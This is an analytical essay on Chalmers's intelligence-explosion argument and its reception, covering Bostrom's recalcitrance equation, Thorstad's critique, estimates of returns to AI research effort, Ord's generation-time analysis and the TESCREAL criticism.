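A slowdown does much less damage to Chalmers's first premise, because he allowed centuries for human-level AI. It could matter more to his third. If research has been slowing despite more researchers and better equipment than ever, that suggests discoveries get harder as they accumulate, and machines would face the same difficulty. A defender of the premise could reply that human researchers have not become much more intelligent over this period, so their history can't show what would happen if they did. The slowdown is therefore only indirect evidence about the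 proportionality thesis.

In the final chapter, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and traced the trend back to the Big Bang. He measured complexity by energy rate density, the rate at which energy flows through a system relative to its mass, and argued that it has risen through stars, planets and life to human society. Brains, societies and machines now have roughly comparable values. But he saw no reason to think that the next step will be more important than earlier ones, such as the appearance of life, so he accepted only half of the editors' definition.

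### Is it a faith?

Two chapters argue that people believe in the singularity for reasons closer to religion than to science. Diane Proudfoot, concentrating on Kurzweil, developed the idea that singularity belief is a kind of millenarian ideology, the belief that a sudden transformation will soon replace the present world with a perfect one. The promise of immortality as software is an obvious parallel. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the singularity to fideism, the position in Christian thought that faith does not depend on evidence or reason. Heylighen commented on Proudfoot's chapter, and Vinge and Michael Anissimov commented on the other.

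In a review that the editors reposted on the volume's blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, the sociologist Ted Goertzel called the sceptics more "fideistic" than the people they criticised. He complained that they went to great pains to show that nobody can prove the singularity with mathematical or logical certainty, which none of the authors had claimed to do, and that much of their criticism applied to Kurzweil's popular book and not to the more careful essays printed beside it. Goertzel, whose son Ben had written one of the chapters, is hardly a neutral judge, but he is right that people can believe something without proof and without relying on faith, as when they expect another large earthquake in Japan.

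The charge is easier to assess against a definite argument such as Chalmers's, where one can ask what supports each premise.

Chalmers's two arguments for premise 1 appeal to ordinary facts about brains and natural selection, so critics can attack them with other facts. Shulman and Bostrom did this, and Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, which a fideist would have had no reason to do.

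Premise 2 is partly a guess about how research will go, but it fits what has happened with most technologies, and events could prove it wrong.

The charge has some force against premise 3, because Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Anyone who was certain of the premise on that basis would be going beyond the evidence. But Chalmers treated it as a hypothesis, which he was not certain of and wanted other people to examine.

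His conclusion was also conditional on the absence of defeaters, whereas millenarian prophecies don't usually list what could prevent the end of the world.

The resemblance to religion is much closer in what Chalmers wrote about uploading. His hope that superintelligent successors would reconstruct him is close to a hope of resurrection, even if he partly meant it as a joke. Proudfoot's comparison applies naturally to such hopes, but someone who found them absurd could still accept all three premises of the argument. A resemblance to religion is a reason to check whether people want a prediction to be true, and then to look at the evidence more carefully, but it does not show that the prediction is false. Besides making the charge of faith, Bringsjord had argued in the symposium that ordinary computers could never match human minds.

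### Reviews

Scholarly journals gave the book only modest attention. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* in four pages of *Minds and Machines*, a journal on AI and philosophy. He cited only Kurzweil's 2005 book and his own Russian-language study of long-run history and global forecasting. The absence of Good and Chalmers suggests that he placed the volume among forecasts of civilisation's future more than in the debate over the intelligence explosion.

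Linstone found the volume well organised and the sceptical part the most provocative. His only complaint was that the editors had neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject, such as a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski thought the book clarified the concept of a singularity and showed it to be ambiguous. He said it was perhaps a first step towards empirical models that could test how plausible the different scenarios are.

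The editors collected many shorter endorsements, nearly all of them favourable. The more useful ones include a reservation. David Wood, who chaired the group London Futurists, admired the project but thought that the contributors often talked past one another and disagreed too much over fundamentals for a new field to have begun. The Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd recommended the book, but the arguments on both sides interested him less than how many serious people cared about the topic. He valued the book for what it reveals about its contributors' views of reason, human nature and progress.

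The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey noted that the volume didn't address whether the repeated self-improvement that a singularity requires might be provably impossible, like solving the halting problem with a Turing machine. He added that the editors may have left this out because nobody yet had much to say about it.

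## Whether smarter designers keep producing smarter designers: work since 2013

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that design ability rises in step with intelligence. After 2012, most writers who took it up turned it into a question about rates, asking how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces and whether the same effort produces less as machines get better.

Yudkowsky posed the question in this form in a 2013 technical report for MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thought the key issue was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to develop better hardware or algorithms. He looked for evidence in human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He also proposed that people on each side of the argument write down a formal curve for these returns, so that they could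 use historical evidence to rule some out.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom offered the best-known formula a year later, in his book *Superintelligence*. It makes the rate at which a system's intelligence I rises equal to optimisation power O divided by recalcitrance R:

dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power (O) is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance (R) is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence (I). When a system works on its own design, O rises with I. If O equals I, the outcome depends entirely on how R changes.

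| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays the same (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | Exponential |
| Rises with the square root (R = √I) | dI/dt = √I | Quadratic |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | Linear |

The second row comes closest to Chalmers's thesis, because in that case a machine that is 10% more intelligent improves 10% faster. Bostrom's illustration used the first row. He supposed a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while its builders' effort stayed roughly constant, which implies that recalcitrance was falling as capacity rose. He then let the system add its own effort.

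Suppose that a system's intelligence, I, starts at 1, the level at which it contributes as much to its own improvement as its builders do. Then dI/dt = cI(1 + I), where c is ln 2/18 per month, and the time needed to reach level I is ln(2I/(1 + I))/c. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting value just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. These results match the figures that the philosopher David Thorstad attributes to Bostrom in his long critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Bostrom thought it highly likely that superintelligence would take somewhere between minutes and years to emerge, though he did not base that estimate on this example alone.

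### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's reply

The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepted that machines might one day surpass people, but *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gave six arguments that a runaway was improbable. Roman Yampolskiy, a contributor to both the 2012 symposium and the Springer volume, answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He pointed out that he had made almost the same arguments a year before Walsh, though he had reached the opposite conclusion.

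Of Walsh's six objections, the one about what he called meta-intelligence bears most directly on proportionality. Walsh thought that believers in a singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy answered that a machine better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He admitted that this possibility "remains a speculation" and called the objection probably the strongest of the six. His answer shows only that such a machine would be better than human designers, which Walsh can accept.

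Walsh also argued, as McDermott had, that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed bounded. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does, but its sum passes 100 only after about 10⁴³ terms, so large gains would also require much faster steps.

Like Vinge, Walsh used the example of a sped-up dog, which he thought would still never play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter 2018), a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, gives a better answer by pointing to brain emulation. An emulated human can already play chess and do research before being sped up. At a million times normal speed, it would do more than a thousand years of thinking in a day.

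Walsh also asked why the human level should be the threshold at which self-improvement takes off. Yampolskiy appealed to the theory of computation, in which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can. That seems beside the point, since people have long had this ability without an intelligence explosion. A more mundane answer is that as long as machines are worse than human researchers at some necessary task, people have to do it, and they limit the pace. The pace can then change once people are no longer needed, even if nothing about human intelligence is special.

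Walsh's remaining two arguments were that physics limits intelligence and that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. Yampolskiy agreed with both, but thought the limits might be too far off to matter and that a superintelligence need not solve unsolvable problems. Everitt and colleagues judged Walsh's case "far from conclusive" and found little consensus on what would follow human-level AI.

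### Could a machine improve its own predictions?

Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, attacked Bostrom's equation directly. If recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, as optimisation power does, then

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

where a, b, c and d are positive. As I grows, the right-hand side approaches a/c, a constant. Growth is therefore linear in the long run, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, concluded that there would be no explosion. One reason to expect rising recalcitrance is that a system would collect the easy improvements first.

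He then tried to find out how recalcitrant one important ability is. He chose prediction, because almost any goal requires it, and modelled a predictor as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. Such an agent can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but it cannot do better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
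- It can start from better prior beliefs. Benthall argued that it has no intelligent way to choose these, because whatever it learns comes from data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

A system that only rewrites its own code soon runs out of things to improve, and further progress depends on how hard it is to obtain hardware and data.

The conclusion about data is useful and anticipated a good deal of later discussion. The rest of the argument is weaker. We learn little from a limit on accuracy and speed unless we know how far today's systems are from it. The claim about priors also depends on treating the agent as a single, fixed reasoner. An AI that designs its successor can try a thousand learning algorithms, each with different built-in assumptions, and keep the one that predicts best on data it has set aside. In Benthall's terms that is learning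 from data, but it requires no new data from the world. Much of what AI researchers do is this kind of testing.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Chalmers had regretted that his commentators did not examine proportionality closely. Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, did so. He granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubted only that their intelligence would keep growing fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity.

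If intelligence grows by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years; if it doubles every two years, the same increase takes 20. Thorstad considered even the faster rate often too slow for an explosion, and noted that most authors have in mind something closer to the hyperbolic growth Bostrom described. But Chalmers allowed "decades" for the step from AI+ to AI++, so doubling every two years might well be fast enough for his argument. Some of Thorstad's objections therefore count more against Bostrom than against Chalmers.

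Thorstad gave five grounds for doubt. The first was that periods of very rapid growth usually end, so a claim that one will continue through many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence. His example was a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and implied an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad next argued that good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised agricultural research spending by more than 60% while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept Moore's law going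 from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so each doubling took far more work. Thorstad thought clever machines would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

He also expected bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power are likely to be in that last tenth. He had further doubts because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

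Thorstad's last argument was that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear gains in all five. He added that if intelligence did rise in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because transistor counts on the best chips rose by that factor. He thought anyone who believes this should explain what they mean by intelligence.

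The evidence from games is less damaging than it looks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds against a given opponent by ten. This point doesn't apply to the evidence from weather forecasts or protein folding, and it doesn't show that the odds of winning are the better scale. But "linear progress" in chess depends partly on the choice of scale, a measurement problem that Hutter and Chalmers had already met.

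#### Against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad found only one piece of evidence for proportionality in Chalmers's paper, the comparison between Turing and an average person. He objected that it covers a single moment, and the most favourable one, since nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in the 1940s. He also thought that Chalmers had conflated intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. The gap in design ability between Turing and the average person was not small, and it is unclear that Turing's machines had any design ability.

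Both objections seem right, but they only leave the thesis unsupported and do not show that it is false. Thorstad seems to have softened his position slightly on this point. In the abstract of his working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he calls the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", and in the published abstract he calls them "undersupported". He still writes in the published text that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is more than the five grounds establish.

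Thorstad examined each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems would be easy to improve. Bostrom argued that engineers could improve the first brain emulation quickly, and that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress and run on more hardware. Thorstad accepted all of this but saw no reason to think such gains would continue for long, and he noted that Bostrom expected diminishing returns for emulation. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly become able to reason about its own improvement. Thorstad thought these suggestions merely restated the hope of an intelligence explosion.

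The weakest premise is the historical one behind Bostrom's illustration, that intelligence doubled every 18 months on constant effort. Hardware performance doubled at roughly that rate, but intelligence did not rise in proportion to it, and the effort was far from constant. Correcting either mistake raises the estimate of recalcitrance. Thorstad argued that with both corrected, Bostrom's equation does not even give exponential growth.

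### Returns to research effort

Thorstad wrote that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number and speed of the researchers would also compound, and economists have a way of comparing the two effects.

The starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It relates the growth of technology A to the number of researchers L:

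dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is productivity per researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating one another's work, so that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The exponent β, which is positive, is Thorstad's pond, because later ideas are harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, growth in A slows down. But if A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, then L is proportional to A. Substituting this gives

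dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson summed up the balance in one number, r, the returns to research effort. r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it equals λ/β in Jones's notation. The threshold is r = 1.

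As a simple case, suppose that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the software doing the work has become 2^r times as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so doubling times shrink by about 13% a step. At r = 0.7 it is 1.23, so they lengthen by about 23%. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 10 months at r = 1.2 and about 15 months at r = 0.7.

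| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling of effort | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| Time until software is 100 times better | 4 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| Time until software is 1,000 times better | 5 years | 10 years | 79 years |

In this model improvement never stops, even at r = 0.7, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The value of r therefore mostly affects whether the "soon after" in Chalmers's third premise holds. The decades he allows would be enough for a hundredfold improvement at r = 0.7, though probably not for a thousandfold one.

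Thorstad's own example of declining productivity is far above the threshold on this measure. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times, or roughly five doublings of hardware for each doubling of effort. Falling research productivity alone is therefore not an argument against an explosion. The ratio doesn't show that hardware could explode, because making chips takes factories as well as researchers, and Thorstad would say that a transistor is not a unit of intelligence.

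Estimates for software are lower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The review's 22 authors include Eth, Davidson and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses about 1.25, from earlier work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. According to Chan and colleagues, if returns stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

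Returns would have to stay at these levels over a wide range of improvement, which is a demanding condition. In the simple model above, the pace becomes ten times as fast once software is about 130 times better than at the start if r = 1.9, or a million times better if r = 1.2. Nobody has data on returns over such a range. Thorstad objects that the Turing example samples only one point on a curve. His objection applies here in a milder form, since these estimates cover a stretch of the curve and come from the right field.

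The economists are also addressing a slightly different question from Chalmers, who was asking about smarter designers. Ord points out that if A measures computational efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability running on the same chips. He treats this labour model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency, and he says that nobody has yet properly modelled improvements in intelligence. He may be right that it is a lower bound, but a million researchers of ordinary ability might get stuck where one better researcher would not, so a model of both would be useful.

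In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" where they can, because on some definitions it covers almost any technology that helps to improve itself. They ask instead when there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, though some people have assumed it would. At r = 0.7, progress slows even when software does all the research.

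### How short a generation can get

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a system has to finish its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Ord proves that the capability of successive generations of machines reaches infinity in a finite time only if the times the generations take add up to a finite total and their gains in capability add up to infinity. If generation n takes 1/n of a year, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains. If it takes slightly less, 1/n^1.01 of a year, capability reaches infinity even when generation n adds only 1/n. Yampolskiy's slowly growing series would then be enough, because the machines would get through more than 10⁴³ steps in the time available.

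Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Chan and colleagues say a large training run currently takes three months or more. If each generation kept taking three months, there would be four a year, and capability could grow very fast but could not become infinite. After ten years it would be about 45 times higher with a 10% gain per generation, and a trillion times higher with a doubling per generation.

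The version of an explosion that Ord finds most plausible has several phases. Growth begins at the steady exponential rate that human researchers achieve. It speeds up as AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential when they can get no shorter, and finally levels off at some ceiling, which might be well below the highest possible intelligence. This is less dramatic than Bostrom's curve, but it is compatible with everything Chalmers claimed, since his argument did not require infinite growth. Ord also warns that speeding up research tenfold would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

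He also shows that measurements cannot settle in advance whether growth runs to infinity, because that depends on returns at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Today's returns are some evidence for an explosion if they are high and against one if they are low, but they could change. This limitation applies equally to Thorstad's appeal to the history of research and to the estimates of r.

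### AI research by AI

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so the question is no longer purely theoretical. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, and the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

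These figures measure how much of the work AI does. Research may go only slightly faster if the remaining work takes people as long as before, as Hanson's arithmetic about the last few per cent implies. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

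Computing power may be the most serious obstacle, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if the experiments needed to improve the best models grow in proportion to the models, but that it might if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Chan and colleagues think nobody knows which is true. They are less worried about data, at least for AI research itself. There will be too little internet text to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028, but in coding and mathematics a model can generate its own attempts and check whether they work. Benthall's objection is therefore strongest in fields such as biology, where checking requires slow and expensive real-world tests.

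*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk 2026) makes a similar point with a formula. If a researcher picks the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random, and a fraction q of ideas are good, the chance of picking a good one is b + (1 − b)q. When one in ten ideas is good, a researcher with b = 0.9 finds good ones about 4.8 times as often as a researcher with b = 0.1. However rare good ideas become, this advantage never exceeds nine times, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Each test also takes the same time whoever chose it. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed about 95 times as long with slow physical tests as with digital ones.

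The model gives intelligence a very small role, though. A better scientist also thinks of ideas that were not on the list and designs experiments that take less time or rule out many ideas at once. Luuk accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital. So the argument is more relevant to how fast a superintelligence could develop new physical technologies than to whether a superintelligence will exist.

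Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that most programs that try to improve themselves without much help soon level off. A language model that criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback it sometimes gets worse. More elaborate systems that rewrite their own code still rely on tests that people have written.

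Zhang and colleagues connect this with von Neumann's idea, from the late 1940s, that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones. If he was right, proportionality could be false for simple designers and true for sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on whether a system can form and use an adequate description of itself, which they think current language models cannot do. This seems doubtful as a general requirement, since human engineers have built every AI so far without a complete description of their own brains. Aleksander had argued in 2012 that a designer needs complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that a designer can find what works by experiment, which still seems a good answer.

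The levelling-off is also less discouraging for AI companies' systems, which get constant feedback from experiments and tests, than for isolated programs. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, joined Chan as a co-author in calling for urgent preparation.

### Chalmers on timing

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. He sounded considerably less cautious about AI in "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?", a 2023 essay for *Boston Review*. He thought it would not be unreasonable to be more than 50% confident that, within a decade, systems built on language models would behave in ways comparable to animals we take to be conscious and have the main features that models then lacked, such as unified agency. His subject was consciousness, and he left open whether human-level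 AI, a higher bar, would arrive in the same period, so this was not a new date for the 2010 forecast. But in 2010 he had thought that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and by 2023 he was discussing which additions to an existing kind of system might be enough.

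## Whether academic treatment gave the argument standing or detached it from futurism

Chalmers wanted to win the intelligence explosion a hearing among academic philosophers and scientists. There are four accounts of how far he succeeded:

- His paper made the subject respectable enough for academics to work on.
- It separated Good's argument from the futurists' forecasts and hopes.
- It changed little, because many of the people who responded already belonged to the movement and few philosophers followed them.
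- The subject stayed as closely tied to futurism as before, whoever wrote about it.

Some of these are compatible. An argument can become respectable by shedding its forecasts, for example, and still attract few philosophers.

### Permission to publish

Luke Muehlhauser thought that some junior academics were already interested in the subject but lacked social permission to publish on it, and he argued in a 2011 post that Chalmers's paper had given them that permission. He thought decision theory, cognitive science and many other fields still needed something similar, but he expected research on friendly AI to start moving into the academic mainstream that year.

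Muehlhauser was not a neutral judge, since he went on to run the Singularity Institute, as the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* records, but his claim is still plausible. Some supporters thought their main problem was what the philosopher David Lewis called the incredulous stare, the reaction he met when he argued that all possible worlds are real. Such a reaction can't be refuted, but it is harder to react that way to a colleague who can cite a famous philosopher.

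Hutter similarly wrote in 2012 that the idea had taken decades to spread from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers. He called Chalmers's paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of it in a respected philosophy journal. Hutter worked in universities, so his opinion is some evidence of how academics saw the paper, but he agreed with essentially everything in it and so was hardly typical of them.

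Some people who stood to gain were less sure that the journal would help them. When Muehlhauser (lukeprog 2012) announced the first symposium issue on LessWrong in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, several readers were dismayed by Tipler's paper. One noted that Tipler insisted the universe is closed, against the consensus among cosmologists. Another wondered whether the Singularity Institute should be publishing in philosophy journals at all, if the aim was to gain status by appearing beside respected thinkers. A third pointed out that editors often solicit the responses for a special issue and give them little critical review, though he did not know whether that had happened here. One reader found a ranking that placed the journal above *Ethics* and *Noûs*, two leading philosophy journals, and suspected the ranking was broken.

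These comments are casual, but the one about special issues is good. An invited commentary shows that its author was willing to write about the subject, but it is much weaker evidence that other experts thought it worth printing. Reprints might be better evidence, because the editor has chosen the paper over many others.

Chalmers's paper did well by this measure. In 2016 Chalmers reprinted it in the second edition of *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a reader from the academic publisher Wiley, and again in *The Singularity*, a book edited by Awret. Its section on uploading had appeared in *Intelligence Unbound* in 2014. But each book had an editor who was already involved in discussion of the paper. Awret had edited the symposium, and his book came from the journal's own publisher. Susan Schneider, who edited the Wiley reader, had written a commentary with Corabi, and Broderick, who co-edited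 *Intelligence Unbound*, had also written one.

The Wiley reader is the most significant of the three because teachers assign such books to students who have never heard of the Singularity Institute. By 2016, a student could meet the argument in a philosophy course. But this respectability was limited, because students met the argument alongside time travel, as the book's title shows.

### Keeping the mechanism and dropping the forecasts

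The case for detachment starts from Chalmers's rejection of exponential trends in computer hardware as a guide, though he kept Good's loop. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the conviction among many experts that human-level AI is close goes back to the singularitarian movement of the 1980s and 1990s, which grew partly out of those trends. Chalmers also allowed centuries where advocates had allowed decades. He wrote that this made the prediction "conservative rather than radical" while keeping it close enough to be interesting.

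Chalmers kept the word "singularity" and stated which sense he meant. Bostrom dropped it in *Superintelligence* (2014) in favor of more precise terms. He explained in the opening chapter that people had used the word confusedly, in many senses, that it had picked up techno-utopian associations with an almost millenarian air, and that most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument. Chalmers's definition resolves the ambiguity but doesn't remove the associations, which readers already have.

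It is less clear that academics separated the argument from futurism, because people inside the movement were doing the same, partly before Chalmers and partly alongside him. Yudkowsky had already distinguished the intelligence explosion from Kurzweil's trends in 2007, and Chalmers cited him for it. Bostrom had been writing about "superintelligence" since 1998. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon dropped the assumption of exponential progress from their own case, and a year later the Singularity Institute removed "Singularity" from its name.

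Chalmers also kept some of what a futurist would recognise. Much of his paper is about uploading, the part closest to the futurists' hopes. His excerpt in *Intelligence Unbound* contains that discussion without the argument for an explosion, which was supposed to be the rigorous part. The same book includes a chapter on uploading by Pigliucci, who had thought Chalmers's argument for an explosion was empty, so the topic did attract a critic.

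Later authors have also put back some of what Chalmers removed. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, has a short section on the singularity that cites Chalmers for the claim that superintelligent systems would quickly improve themselves or build better ones, and Kurzweil for the claim that AI would from then on be out of human control and hard to predict. Chalmers thought we might keep some control if we went slowly and studied each generation, so the combined account is closer to Vinge's event horizon than to the 2010 paper.

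Chalmers's long timescale has fared no better. Luuk argues against the intelligence explosion as stated in what he calls "canonical sources", which are Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days, and Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less. Luuk's references include both of Chalmers's papers, but he does not argue against Chalmers's version, in which the last step might take decades. Chalmers's argument also ends with the existence of a superintelligent system, which is only one of Luuk's six conditions for a sudden catastrophe. The others include the system being able to quickly get the knowledge it needs and turn that knowledge into control.

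Chalmers produced a version of the argument that does not depend on Kurzweil's curves, and readers can use it to assess Good's reasoning, but it did not become the standard version.

### Insiders and newcomers

Seven of the symposium's 28 authors could be counted as insiders. Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil and Shulman had all kept the idea of a singularity under discussion before 2010. Goertzel had worked for the Singularity Institute, Schmidhuber had spoken at the same 2009 summit as Chalmers, and Broderick had published a popular book about the singularity, *The Spike*, in 1997.

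Those seven wrote six of the 26 articles, none of which was among the seven articles that Chalmers counted as wholly sceptical. Of the other twenty, ten were at least sympathetic, nine were sceptical to some degree, and one he did not place. There would probably have been fewer hostile articles if insiders had dominated. A few authors could be classified differently, but newcomers would still be the majority unless "insider" were defined very broadly.

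The result is even clearer among the philosophers, because Bostrom was the only one of the nine on the list of insiders. The claim that many contributors were insiders is therefore true of only some groups, and the philosophers were mostly new to the subject.

The symposium attracted fewer prominent philosophers than its organisers had expected. In 2011 the list of people who had agreed to contribute included Ned Block, Paul Churchland, Dennett, Prinz, McDermott, Kurzweil, the novelist Robert Sawyer and the writer Kevin Kelly. Block, Churchland, Sawyer and Kelly are not among the 28 authors. Block's absence was a particular loss, because Chalmers had set aside Block's objection to machine minds by defining intelligence as behaviour, and the symposium contains no response from Block. But people withdraw from such projects for many ordinary reasons, and nothing suggests that these four withdrew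 because they thought the subject disreputable.

The stronger evidence for the claim that little changed comes from later work. Schneider and Steinhart both went on to write books about minds in machines, but they focused on consciousness and survival. Chalmers had called the proportionality thesis the key issue, but no philosopher examined it at length until Thorstad's working paper in 2022, ten years after the symposium.

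Citations suggest the same conclusion. The PhilArchive record for the reprint of Chalmers's paper in Awret's book showed 70 citations in early 2025, about five a year since 2010. That is respectable for a philosophy paper but low given its claim that the singularity may be the most important event in the planet's history. The record displays four of the citing works: Hayden Wilkinson's article on gambles with tiny chances of enormous value, Christian List's on group agents and AI, Brett Karlan and Colin Allen's on giving wisdom to learning machines, and Thorstad's critique. Only Thorstad's is about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Four out of 70 is a small sample, but it suggests that philosophers often cite the paper in passing while working on something else.

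Bostrom's book reached a far wider public. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, and Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the topic. Both were among the founders of OpenAI that December. Comparing citation counts directly would not be very informative, because PhilArchive mostly covers philosophy and much of the book's readership is outside the field. Still, the book seems more likely than the symposium to have carried the idea from academia to the people building AI.

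### The TESCREAL criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* that the connection with futurism never broke. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one bundle. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes transhumanism as the bundle's backbone and singularitarianism as a variation on transhumanism.

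Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do more or less anything. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the article, they studied the writings of leading figures, reporting on the money behind the projects, and the history of eugenics. They concluded that the ideologies have four things in common:

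- They descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and many people belong to several of them at once.
- They predict either utopia or the end of humanity, as some religions do.
- Discriminatory attitudes are common among their followers, along with a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the early eugenicists.
- They have great influence, because billionaires have put enormous sums into them.

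In *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that this influence in Silicon Valley began in about 2015, and that companies are racing to build AGI because the movement sees it as the way to utopia.

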